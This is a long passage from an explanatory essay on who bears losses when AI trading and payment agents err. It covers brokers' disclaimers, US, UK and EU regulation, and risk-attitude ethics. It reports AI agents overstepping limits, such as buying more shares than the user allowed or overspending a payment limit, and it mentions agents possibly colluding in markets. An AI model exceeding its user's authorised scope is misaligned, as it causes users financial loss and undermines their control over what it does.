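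For a single person, Buchak's rule is a sensible stopgap if the agent applies it to outcomes rather than actions, because doing nothing can be the riskier choice. If an unconscious patient is getting worse, waiting may allow the worst outcome, so a cautious agent recommends treatment, preferably one that doctors can stop. The agent should tell the patient's surrogate that it assumed a cautious attitude, and drop that assumption as soon as someone who knows the patient can correct it.

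## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

Some losses will get past every test and limit that Maria uses. Whether anyone else should pay for them depends on what went wrong. Suppose the share fund falls 30% overnight, before her agent can sell anything. She could lose money in four ways:

| What went wrong | What the agent held | Maria's loss | Loss beyond what she accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent followed her settings | $40,000 in the share fund | $12,000 | none |
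| The agent misread her settings | $40,000 in a technology fund, which fell 45% | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| The agent exceeded her settings | $64,000 in the share fund | $19,200 | $7,200 |
| Her settings never suited her | $80,000 in the share fund, because she asked for "maximum growth" | $24,000 | $12,000 |

Nobody owes Maria anything if the agent followed settings that suited her, because she accepted the risk of a fall and would have kept the profit from a rise. In the other cases, she would have lost $12,000 even if everything had gone to plan, so the most she could fairly claim is the amount in the last column.

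If an agent loses an investor's money by misreading her instruction, she would most obviously seek compensation from the company that supplies the agent. If the agent bought more than she allowed, she could also seek compensation from the broker for accepting the order, if the broker had agreed to enforce her limit. If the agent's settings never suited her, she would have to show that somebody recommended them.

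Brokers reasonably worry about such claims, because a customer who could keep the gains from some errors and recover the losses from others would have a reason to write vague instructions.

### The brokers' terms

In August 2026, Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer:

| Platform | What the customer accepts |
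|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk for the agent's trades |
| Public | Sole responsibility for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for checking instructions before switching the agent on |
| SoFi | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of departing from the strategy's rules |
| Coinbase | Full responsibility for trading, including when the agent's output is wrong |
| Webull | Sole responsibility for checking orders and watching positions |

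Robinhood's own pages match this account. It tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", and elsewhere that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents customers connect. According to Finder, its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. This comparison could show that an agent misread Maria's settings, but she would still bear the loss under Robinhood's terms.

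The Robinhood page that advertises its built-in agents carries the same disclaimer about third-party agents, even though Robinhood can't as easily describe these agents as something the customer brought along. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, gives an idea of the company's reasoning. Robinhood supplies the tools and the interface, but the agreement attributes the agent's output to an outside company's language model and the strategy to the tester. Switching the agent off doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ.

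Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term in which a customer waives compliance with the Act or its rules. The disclaimers therefore protect a broker only where the broker owed the customer no duty under the Act or its rules.

### Why investor insurance does not help

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a US broker fails and their assets are missing. The limit is $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, according to Finder. If Maria's broker failed and her $40,000 of fund shares and $40,000 of cash were missing, SIPC would cover the full amount.

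If an investor's agent buys the wrong fund through a solvent broker, she still owns everything her account shows, but it is worth less than she hoped. SIPC doesn't cover falls in value or bad advice, nor does it protect cryptocurrency that customers hold through Robinhood.

### Duties that depend on a recommendation

A human adviser who told Maria to put all $80,000 in shares would have to justify it. US rules set three standards:

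| Standard | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability (FINRA Rule 2111) | Brokers, now mainly to customers other than ordinary investors | Reasonable grounds to think a recommendation fits the customer's finances, needs and risk tolerance |
| Best interest (the SEC's Regulation Best Interest) | Brokers, when they make a recommendation to an ordinary investor | Acting in the customer's best interest, without putting the broker's own interest first |
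| Fiduciary duty (Investment Advisers Act of 1940) | Investment advisers, throughout the relationship | Care and loyalty, including advice that fits the client |

Both standards for brokers apply only to recommendations. If Maria decides to buy shares and types the order into an app, her broker has recommended nothing, so it needn't ask whether she can afford the risk. Robinhood treats an agent's orders the same way and classes the agent's account as "self-directed". On this view, the agent is like a spreadsheet that calculates an order, or a relative whom Maria allows to trade for her. The broker did not choose the agent and may know nothing about her $60,000 line.

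That is a fairly strong argument for an outside agent, but it leaves nobody responsible for noticing that Maria's settings don't suit her. A human adviser would have to ask about her retirement before accepting "maximum growth" as an instruction. An agent might not ask, since models often give more weight to a client's stated willingness to take risk than to the client's circumstances.

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, argues instead that disclaimers don't settle whether someone is giving investment advice. The Advisers Act generally covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, whatever their contract calls it. An agent that studies Maria's finances and picks a fund for her is doing an adviser's work, so the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool to users may legally be her adviser. A software company that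 builds the system for sending an agent's orders to the market might even count as a broker.

This argument is strongest for built-in agents, because the platform chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools. It is much weaker if Maria specifies the fund and the amount and the agent only carries out her plan. The lawyers expect the SEC to decide such questions case by case through enforcement, and the resulting litigation could last for years.

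A company can also accept a fiduciary duty voluntarily. Finder reports that Coinbase Advisor, which is separate from Coinbase's tools for outside agents, is a registered investment adviser with that duty and needs the user's approval before it acts. The terms still make customers fully responsible for their own trading. A fiduciary duty would give Maria a claim for careless or disloyal advice, but not for losses from an ordinary fall in the market.

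### US regulators and lawmakers

Seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC about these gaps in a letter of 23 June. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of a broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents would have to act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as position limits, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. They requested answers to 13 questions by 31 July. In August, Finder found no report of a public reply.

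In October the SEC published its 2027 priorities for inspecting firms. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that inspectors will check whether firms' algorithms give advice consistent with investors' profiles. The same month, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", according to Jarvis (2026). This scrutiny helps people whose human adviser uses AI, but it doesn't settle whether a customer's own agent is giving advice.

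FINRA has also relied on its existing rules. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, explains that these rules apply when brokers use AI, including Rule 3110, which requires brokers to supervise their business. The chapter lists the danger that an agent will act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", as Maria's did when it bought $64,000 of shares. FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions and restricting what they can do. But this advice is for firms that use or develop agents, and many retail customers use their own.

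Users may also face penalties. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, and an agent could produce that pattern without anyone intending it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reminded firms in a December 2024 staff letter that existing requirements apply to AI. According to LexBlog, the letter did not address how rules that depend on intent apply to an autonomous agent. The Husch Blackwell lawyers think Robinhood's terms suggest that the user would be responsible for an agent's legal violations as well as its losses.

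### The UK and the EU

British regulators have been more explicit about companies' responsibility. In a joint statement reported by Poultney (2026) on 2 November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom said that organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for their use and for obeying existing law. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators also asked businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

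The FCA followed with its own statement in late November. A company can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent gives financial advice or provides payment services, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A regulated firm also stays responsible for compliance whether it built the AI or bought it. Being responsible for compliance doesn't mean the firm must refund every loss. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA told consumers to find out what protections, if any, they have.

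According to CMA guidance published in March, consumer law applies to a company's AI agents as it does to its staff (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). Breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of global turnover.

General-purpose chatbots are a gap in financial regulation. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that tools offering general information without an individual recommendation fall outside it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He was not yet asking for new powers. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review, published in July, had recommended that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agents in finance. It also cites FCA research suggesting that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts within goals they set.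 The review's chair, Sheldon Mills, thought the FCA would need greater authority and wanted the government to examine whether FCA rules should cover models like ChatGPT and Claude, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

EU law leaves a gap similar to the American one. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm must check suitability when it advises a client or manages a portfolio, but a customer can order ordinary shares without that check. So a platform that only carries out an agent's orders can also argue that it gave no advice. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers defective software, but it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses like Maria's. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate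 proposal on liability for AI.

Few of the recent documents bind anyone by themselves:

| Document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Brokers' terms | Yes, between broker and customer, unless the law overrides them |
| House Democrats' letter | No |
| SEC's examination priorities | No, but the duties that inspectors check are |
| FINRA's oversight report | No, but FINRA's rules bind brokers |
| UK regulators' joint statement | No, but the laws it refers to are |
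| FCA's November statement and CMA's guidance | Not by themselves, but the rules on authorisation and consumer protection are |
| Mills Review | No, it makes recommendations |
| MiFID II and the Product Liability Directive | Yes, through the national laws of EU members |

### Payments the user did not want

US law protects consumers better against wrong payments than against bad trades. The Truth in Lending Act limits their liability for unauthorised credit card charges, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits it for unauthorised transfers from bank accounts. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bank generally refunds the customer first, then works out with the other companies involved who bears the loss. But these protections generally exclude payments by someone the customer has allowed to use the card.

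Suppose Maria lets an agent spend up to $30 on a dog toy, and it pays $300 from her bank account. Under the official commentary on the transfer rules, a customer who gives another person access to an account is fully liable for transfers that exceed the permission, until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. If the same rule applies to software, Maria has to seek the extra $270 from the agent's provider. A signed payment mandate would help her prove what she had allowed, but might not entitle her to a refund from the bank.

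Many people in the industry want this treatment for an agent that simply makes a mistake, Quick and colleagues report. Shops and payment companies would then owe nothing, and the user and the agent's provider would settle the loss between them. If the law develops that way, these are the likely results:

| What happened | Likely result for the user |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details from the agent and uses them | The bank refunds the payment |
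| The agent pays too much or buys the wrong thing | No refund from the bank, so the user has to claim from the agent's provider |
| The shop never sends the goods | The user can still dispute a credit card charge |
| The agent keeps paying after the user has told the bank to stop accepting its payments | The bank refunds the later payments |
| The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value | Unclear, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't define "funds" |

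When a customer disputes an online card payment as unauthorised, the loss generally falls on the shop's bank, which passes it to the shop. Quick and colleagues note that this gives shops a reason to block agents. Some people in the industry have proposed sparing shops this loss and requiring ag

s' providers to warn users that their rights to dispute payments are weaker. That would make the rules clearer, but customers would bear more of the losses.

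These questions were still open in mid-2026. At that time, Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* described a survey of more than 4,000 US adults in which only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee. In the UK, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on.

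A user who spots a wrong payment should report it immediately, because US rules generally give only 60 days from the statement on which it appears. The bank may then take weeks or months to decide. Robinhood, for example, allows itself up to 90 days to resolve debit card disputes on its spending accounts and 45 days for transfers, and it gives a provisional credit if it hasn't resolved the dispute within 10 days.

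### Records that show what the user instructed

The log that Maria already keeps can show what her agent did. To recover money she also has to show what she asked for, and the evidence depends on the claim:

| Maria's claim | What she should be able to produce |
|---|---|
| The agent misread her instruction | The exact wording and date, the agent's restatement in numbers, and the order it sent |
| The agent exceeded a limit | A dated screenshot of the limit in the broker's settings, every approval she gave, and the broker's trade confirmations |
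| The settings never suited her | What she told the company about her finances, and any questionnaire or message that led her to choose those settings |
| She did not authorise a payment | The spending limit or signed mandate, the receipt, and any notice telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |

She should also save the terms in force when she switched the agent on, and every later version. She should keep all these records where the agent can't edit them. If she uses an outside agent, the AI company may hold the conversation while the broker holds the orders, so neither has a complete record. The evidence can also count against her, since the log will show if she approved the $64,000 purchase without reading it.

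A complaint is easier to assess if it includes a calculation. For the $64,000 purchase, Maria would write that her limit was $40,000, that the fund fell 30%, and that the extra $24,000 of shares therefore cost her $7,200. She should send this through the broker's official complaints channel and keep a copy. Robinhood's testing agreement says that its agent doesn't log complaints or pass them on, so a complaint typed into the chat may never reach a person.

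## The dispute over full autonomy without understanding the settings

Maria can complain about the $64,000 purchase because she set a limit and knew what it meant. Suppose she had instead picked "aggressive" from a menu, given the agent her whole $80,000 and turned off approvals. The agent could decide what to buy, how much and when. She would not know whether "aggressive" allowed borrowing, or how much she might have left after a bad year.

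Adults may take foolish risks with their own money, but that doesn't oblige anyone to help them. So even if a user may give an agent full autonomy without understanding the settings, it doesn't follow that a company may offer it. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into crypto, but doesn't have to help either.

### The case for delegating

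Many people already rely on financial judgement they couldn't explain. According to *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* (Roberts, 2026), about 53 million US adults work with a financial adviser or planner. Another 250,000 people pay for Robinhood's Strategies, an AI tool guided by human advisers. Probably few of these customers could say how volatile their portfolios are.

People who make their own decisions often do badly. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), studied 66,465 households with accounts at a US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. This is a good reason to trade less, but a weaker reason to hire an AI agent, since most of the agents' accounts on Barton and colleagues' platform lost money. Most of those households would have done better with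 a low-cost index fund than by trading themselves or using an agent.

A better argument is that people need to understand the possible outcomes rather than the parameters. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing the dose of the anaesthetic, provided the surgeon has explained what could go wrong. Similarly, Maria can delegate without knowing that her γ is 3.1, provided she knows that with half her money in shares, she would end one year in 20 with less than $72,600, and that she would have about $60,000 if shares halved. Requiring people to understand the formula would also exclude those who find percentages difficult, who may gain the most from delegating.

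### The case against

Explaining outcomes works only if someone can say what the worst outcome is. Under Maria's own limits, it is a $40,000 loss. If the agent can borrow, sell options and change its strategy, nobody can give her such a figure, so it's hard to see what loss she has agreed to.

Losses can also happen before she has a chance to review them. Crypto prices can fall 5% within an hour, and at a leverage of 5, which was typical in Barton and colleagues' second system, that fall would cost her $20,000.

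Andrew Lo, the MIT professor whose study with Ross examined what drives models' advice, says language models do not yet "have our back". Woods reports that Lo thinks letting agents invest independently would be a bad mistake at present. Models give good and bad advice in the same confident tone, so a user who doesn't understand the settings gets no warning when the advice is bad. A broker could also instruct a model to favour products that earn it commissions. But Lo expects people to delegate investment decisions eventually, once models, the law and consumers' understanding have improved.

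*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that people face more risk as they give up more control to AI systems. The paper ranks these systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. The paper bases its conclusion on a comparison of the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. With fewer human checks, one mistake can lead to several others. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. It recommends systems that leave people some control.

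Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how fast the risk grows with autonomy, and they accept that some benefits grow too. Their autonomy levels also fit trading agents poorly. Maria tells her agent to calculate with code, which could put it on the highest level even though her limits tightly restrict what it can buy. An agent that can only press "buy" would rank lower, but it could ruin her if it traded with borrowed money.

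*Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds some experimental support. In two weeks of tests, its researchers documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents and found the agents unpredictable and hard to control. They also note that people gradually learned to protect themselves from earlier internet threats but have not yet learned to do so with agents.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), a reply to Mitchell and colleagues, accepts that these dangers are real. It supports agents that act within a delegated scope, prove whom they represent and owe their users a fiduciary duty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither defends giving an agent unlimited authority. But the reply relies on a fiduciary duty that brokers' terms for outside agents mostly disclaim.

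Even a very capable agent might not be entitled to make every decision. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) suggests that people may want to make some trade-offs between values themselves. For example, if Maria has to choose between retiring on time and leaving more to her family, the agent can't determine from better forecasts which matters more to her.

### How far an agent resembles a fund

People who defend uninformed delegation often compare an agent to an investment fund. The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others:

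| | Share fund | Agent with full authority | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer understands | Often little | Often little | Yes |
| A bad market | Can halve the value | Can do the same | Yes |
| Range of actions | What the fund's published policy allows | Whatever the account allows | Only if someone narrows the permissions |
| Largest loss | The money invested | Possibly more, with borrowing or options | Only without these |
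| Track record | Often years of results for one portfolio | Short, and possibly different for every user | Not yet |
| Change of method | Usually announced to investors | The company may replace the model overnight | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Many investors and analysts see the same portfolio | Perhaps only the user sees the account | No |

Investors who know little about a fund rely on people who have examined it. In 401(k)s, which are US workplace retirement plans, workers usually choose from a short menu of funds. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain that the plan must show each fund's returns over 1, 5 and 10 years, compare them with a market index, and set the options side by side. They want developers to publish similar records for agents. An AI travel agent's record could include the percentage of flights its users missed and their average wait at the airport.

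Judging a trading agent's skill from its returns would take decades, but a company could soon report how often its agents broke a limit, the most they borrowed and their largest drawdown. These records are easier to produce for agents with fixed settings than for agents that adapt to each user.

The fund comparison therefore supports delegating a narrow task. An agent that may hold only the share fund and cash, with no borrowing and a cap on shares, is much like an ordinary mixed fund, so Maria could reasonably use it without knowing what γ means. The comparison gives little support for using an agent set to "aggressive" with no other limits.

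### Whose attitude to risk the agent should follow

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an agent, and both depend on the user's understanding. A proxy acts as its user would, so she can predict what it will do only if she knows her own attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude its developer chose, and her control comes from making an informed choice between tools. If Maria picks "aggressive" without knowing what it means, she has neither described her own attitude nor made an informed choice.

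The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, distinguishes three views about choosing for someone else. Suppose Maria would put half her money in shares if she saw the possible outcomes:

| View | Whose attitude counts | What the agent could do for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Any reasonable attitude will do | Hold 30%, 50% or perhaps 60% in shares |
| Required | One particular attitude, whatever the user's own is | Apply the same caution to her as to everyone else |
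| Deferential | The user's own, if known | Hold 50% in shares |

The usual argument for deference is that people have a right to run their own lives, and that their attitude to risk partly determines which gambles are good for them. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* defends this view in medicine by extending familiar objections to paternalism. The philosopher Luc Bovens supports the permissive view, arguing that people who feel responsible for someone else may reasonably choose more cautiously than that person would. His argument applies better to a human adviser than to software, though the people who design an agent might feel the same responsibility. Philosophers have defended the required view mainly for cases where nobody knows the person's attitude to risk.

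Much depends on whether a person values caution in itself or only as a means to other goals. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser makes an extremely risky bet that could have lost all the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off and earns slightly more than a safer investment would have. The adviser has still taken something away from the client if the client values safety in itself, but not if caution is only a means to having money.

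Even on the first view, the client has good reason to dismiss the adviser, because the next bet could fail. The adviser may also have wronged the client by acting without informed consent.

Thoma thinks the case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk is strong if they value safety in itself, but much weaker if they value caution only as a means to something else. Someone who always picks the left of two identical lettuces would lose nothing if a helper picked the one on the right. By that reasoning, Maria could let someone else choose her agent's setting, as long as it was reasonable. The comparison works for a choice between 48% and 52% in shares, but not for one between 50% and 100%, because that choice could determine when she retires.

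Thoma also notes that a cautious person might want, or at least tolerate, a more daring representative. Maria could therefore let the agent decide how much risk to take as well as which trades to make. She would still need to know that she was doing so, and how much the agent could lose.

### What a developer should offer

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to divide control between developer and user, from the least developer control to the most:

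| Approach | What it means for Maria |
|---|---|
| Copy the user | The agent adopts her attitude, however extreme |
| Copy the user within guardrails | The agent adopts her attitude unless the company considers it unreasonable |
| Adjustable default | The agent starts with the company's setting and moves partway towards hers |
| Match similar people | The agent adopts the usual attitude of people like her |
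| Menu | She picks from agents whose settings the company has fixed |
| Fixed by situation | The company sets one attitude for savings and another for restaurant bookings |
| Fixed for everything | The agent has the same attitude in every situation |

The first approach depends most on Maria's understanding, because no one corrects a setting she chose by mistake. The last requires nothing from her but probably won't suit her.

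Developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm their users. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a developer would be negligent to release an agent without testing how it behaves at different risk settings. A developer who knew a setting was unreasonably dangerous and offered it anyway would be reckless. They ask whether a company could responsibly sell an assistant that puts all of a client's savings into lottery tickets or fashionable crypto coins. They don't set a general limit on what a company may offer, because that depends on the stakes and the type of decision. Users take on some responsibility when they make an informed choice, but much less when they click "aggressive" without understanding what it does.

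Buchak's rule for people whose risk attitude is unknown favours a cautious default. In an example that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, Buchak is driving a carpool and finds that the back seatbelts are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without working seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the belts. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for one person with dividing benefits and burdens fairly among several.

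Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain is also a harm. If a company's default put 25% of Maria's money in shares instead of 50%, she would lose $10,000 less if share prices halved. But over 20 years, her $80,000 would grow to an average of $184,000 instead of $233,000. A company may still prefer the cautious setting, since customers complain more readily about losses than about gains they never saw. Treating losses as more serious than missed gains is itself a cautious attitude, so a default partly reflects the developer's view of risk.

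The objection is sound, but they go too far in calling it exceedingly likely that someone who always makes the safe choice will end up with far less. By Thorp's formulas, Maria's share fund has about an 80% chance of beating cash over 20 years, so about one in five savers who kept cash instead would end up with more.

### When many agents act alike

A company also has to consider all its customers together, which can change what seems reasonable. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma describes an automated rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue. Across 100 separate emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual user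 may need to be cautious, but one acting for a designer or regulator should be risk neutral.

This reasoning is much less convincing for savings. If a company's agents accept Maria's coin toss, which adds $24,000 or removes $20,000, for 10,000 customers with a separate coin each, the customers will almost certainly gain around $20 million in total. But about 5,000 of them will lose $20,000 each, and the others' gains won't help them retire. If a single coin decides every result, there is an even chance that the customers lose $200 million in total. Thoma's example assumes that emergencies are independent, but customers who hold similar shares tend to gain or lose at the same time, as they would with a single coin.

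Agents can also move the market. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could make price swings worse if they all respond to the same events in the same way. She was warning about the future, as investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. But in *Agents of change*, Breeden expected finance to move quickly towards agents that devise and carry out trading strategies.

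The concern continued into the autumn, when Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder for others to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its November assessment, the committee considered what might happen when many agents react to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

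This problem would remain even if every user understood their settings perfectly. If a million people adopted Maria's position limit, a 20% fall would make their agents sell $8 billion of shares. Investors trade far more than that in US shares each day, but sales concentrated in a few minutes could still push prices down. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry about the opposite case, in which bold agents drive up prices and cautious people feel they have to take more risk to keep up.

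The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find which features of agents cause herding. It is also considering switches that would halt trading across the market if faulty AI caused a crash. A halt could stop a wave of selling. It would also block the sales that Maria's position limit requires, though her cap on shares would still limit her loss.

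### Four compromises

Several proposals would let people use agents without handing over everything:

| Proposal | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious default | Large losses that the user never chose | Some expected gain, especially for bolder users |
| Comprehension check | Consent without a grasp of the worst case | Easy access, especially for people who find numbers hard |
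| Autonomy in stages | Trusting an untested agent with a lot of money | Time, and much of the benefit while the agent is on trial |
| Approval of every order | Trades the user would have refused | Speed, and much of the convenience of an agent |

A cautious default protects people who never open the settings page, but it can't protect a user who switches to "aggressive" with one tap. The company still has to decide what comes with that choice.

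A comprehension check should ask about dollars. Three questions would cover most of what Maria needs to know:

- How much would you have left if shares halved?
- Can the agent lose more than you put in?
- What would you have to give up if that happened?

If she answers "$60,000", "no" and "nothing, but I couldn't lose any more", she understands enough to let the agent manage half in shares. Someone who can't answer needs a clearer explanation or a narrower agent, not a lesson on γ. A company could undermine the check by letting people guess until they pass, then citing the pass against them in a dispute. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent check in after a bad result to see whether the user still accepts the risk. It could say that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether to continue making such decisions.

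Autonomy in stages would give the agent more freedom as it builds a record of good conduct. Maria's agent might begin by proposing orders for her to place, then buy up to $2,000 of the share fund between approvals, and later handle the quarterly rebalancing alone. But an agent that seldom trades builds that record slowly. Maria expects about five approval requests a year, so the agent would need nearly 12 years to make 59 decisions without an error, the same standard as for her tests. Simulated decisions could speed this up, though they don't test the agent under the same conditions as real ones. The agent should return to an earlier stage whenever the company changes its model, and no stage should remove the cap on shares.

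Scalable Capital requires customers to approve every order, and Bitpanda does too unless they consent in advance. Approving each order works for someone who trades a few times a year, but Breeden said in the same speech that having a person check every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. People may also approve requests without reading them, or without noticing how the purchases add up.

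An approval also means little if the person has no time to think. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian after alerting its human test driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. US investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers might similarly try to escape liability by asking users to approve an agent's plan at the last moment.

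For a retail trading agent, the comprehension check seems the best of the four to require, provided the broker also enforces a maximum loss so that the answers are true. Maria could then let the company set γ and approve only large purchases and changes to the limits. She would give up some gains that a freer agent might have made. A company that won't set a maximum loss shouldn't offer full autonomy to customers who can't explain the settings, because it can't tell them what they are agreeing to.
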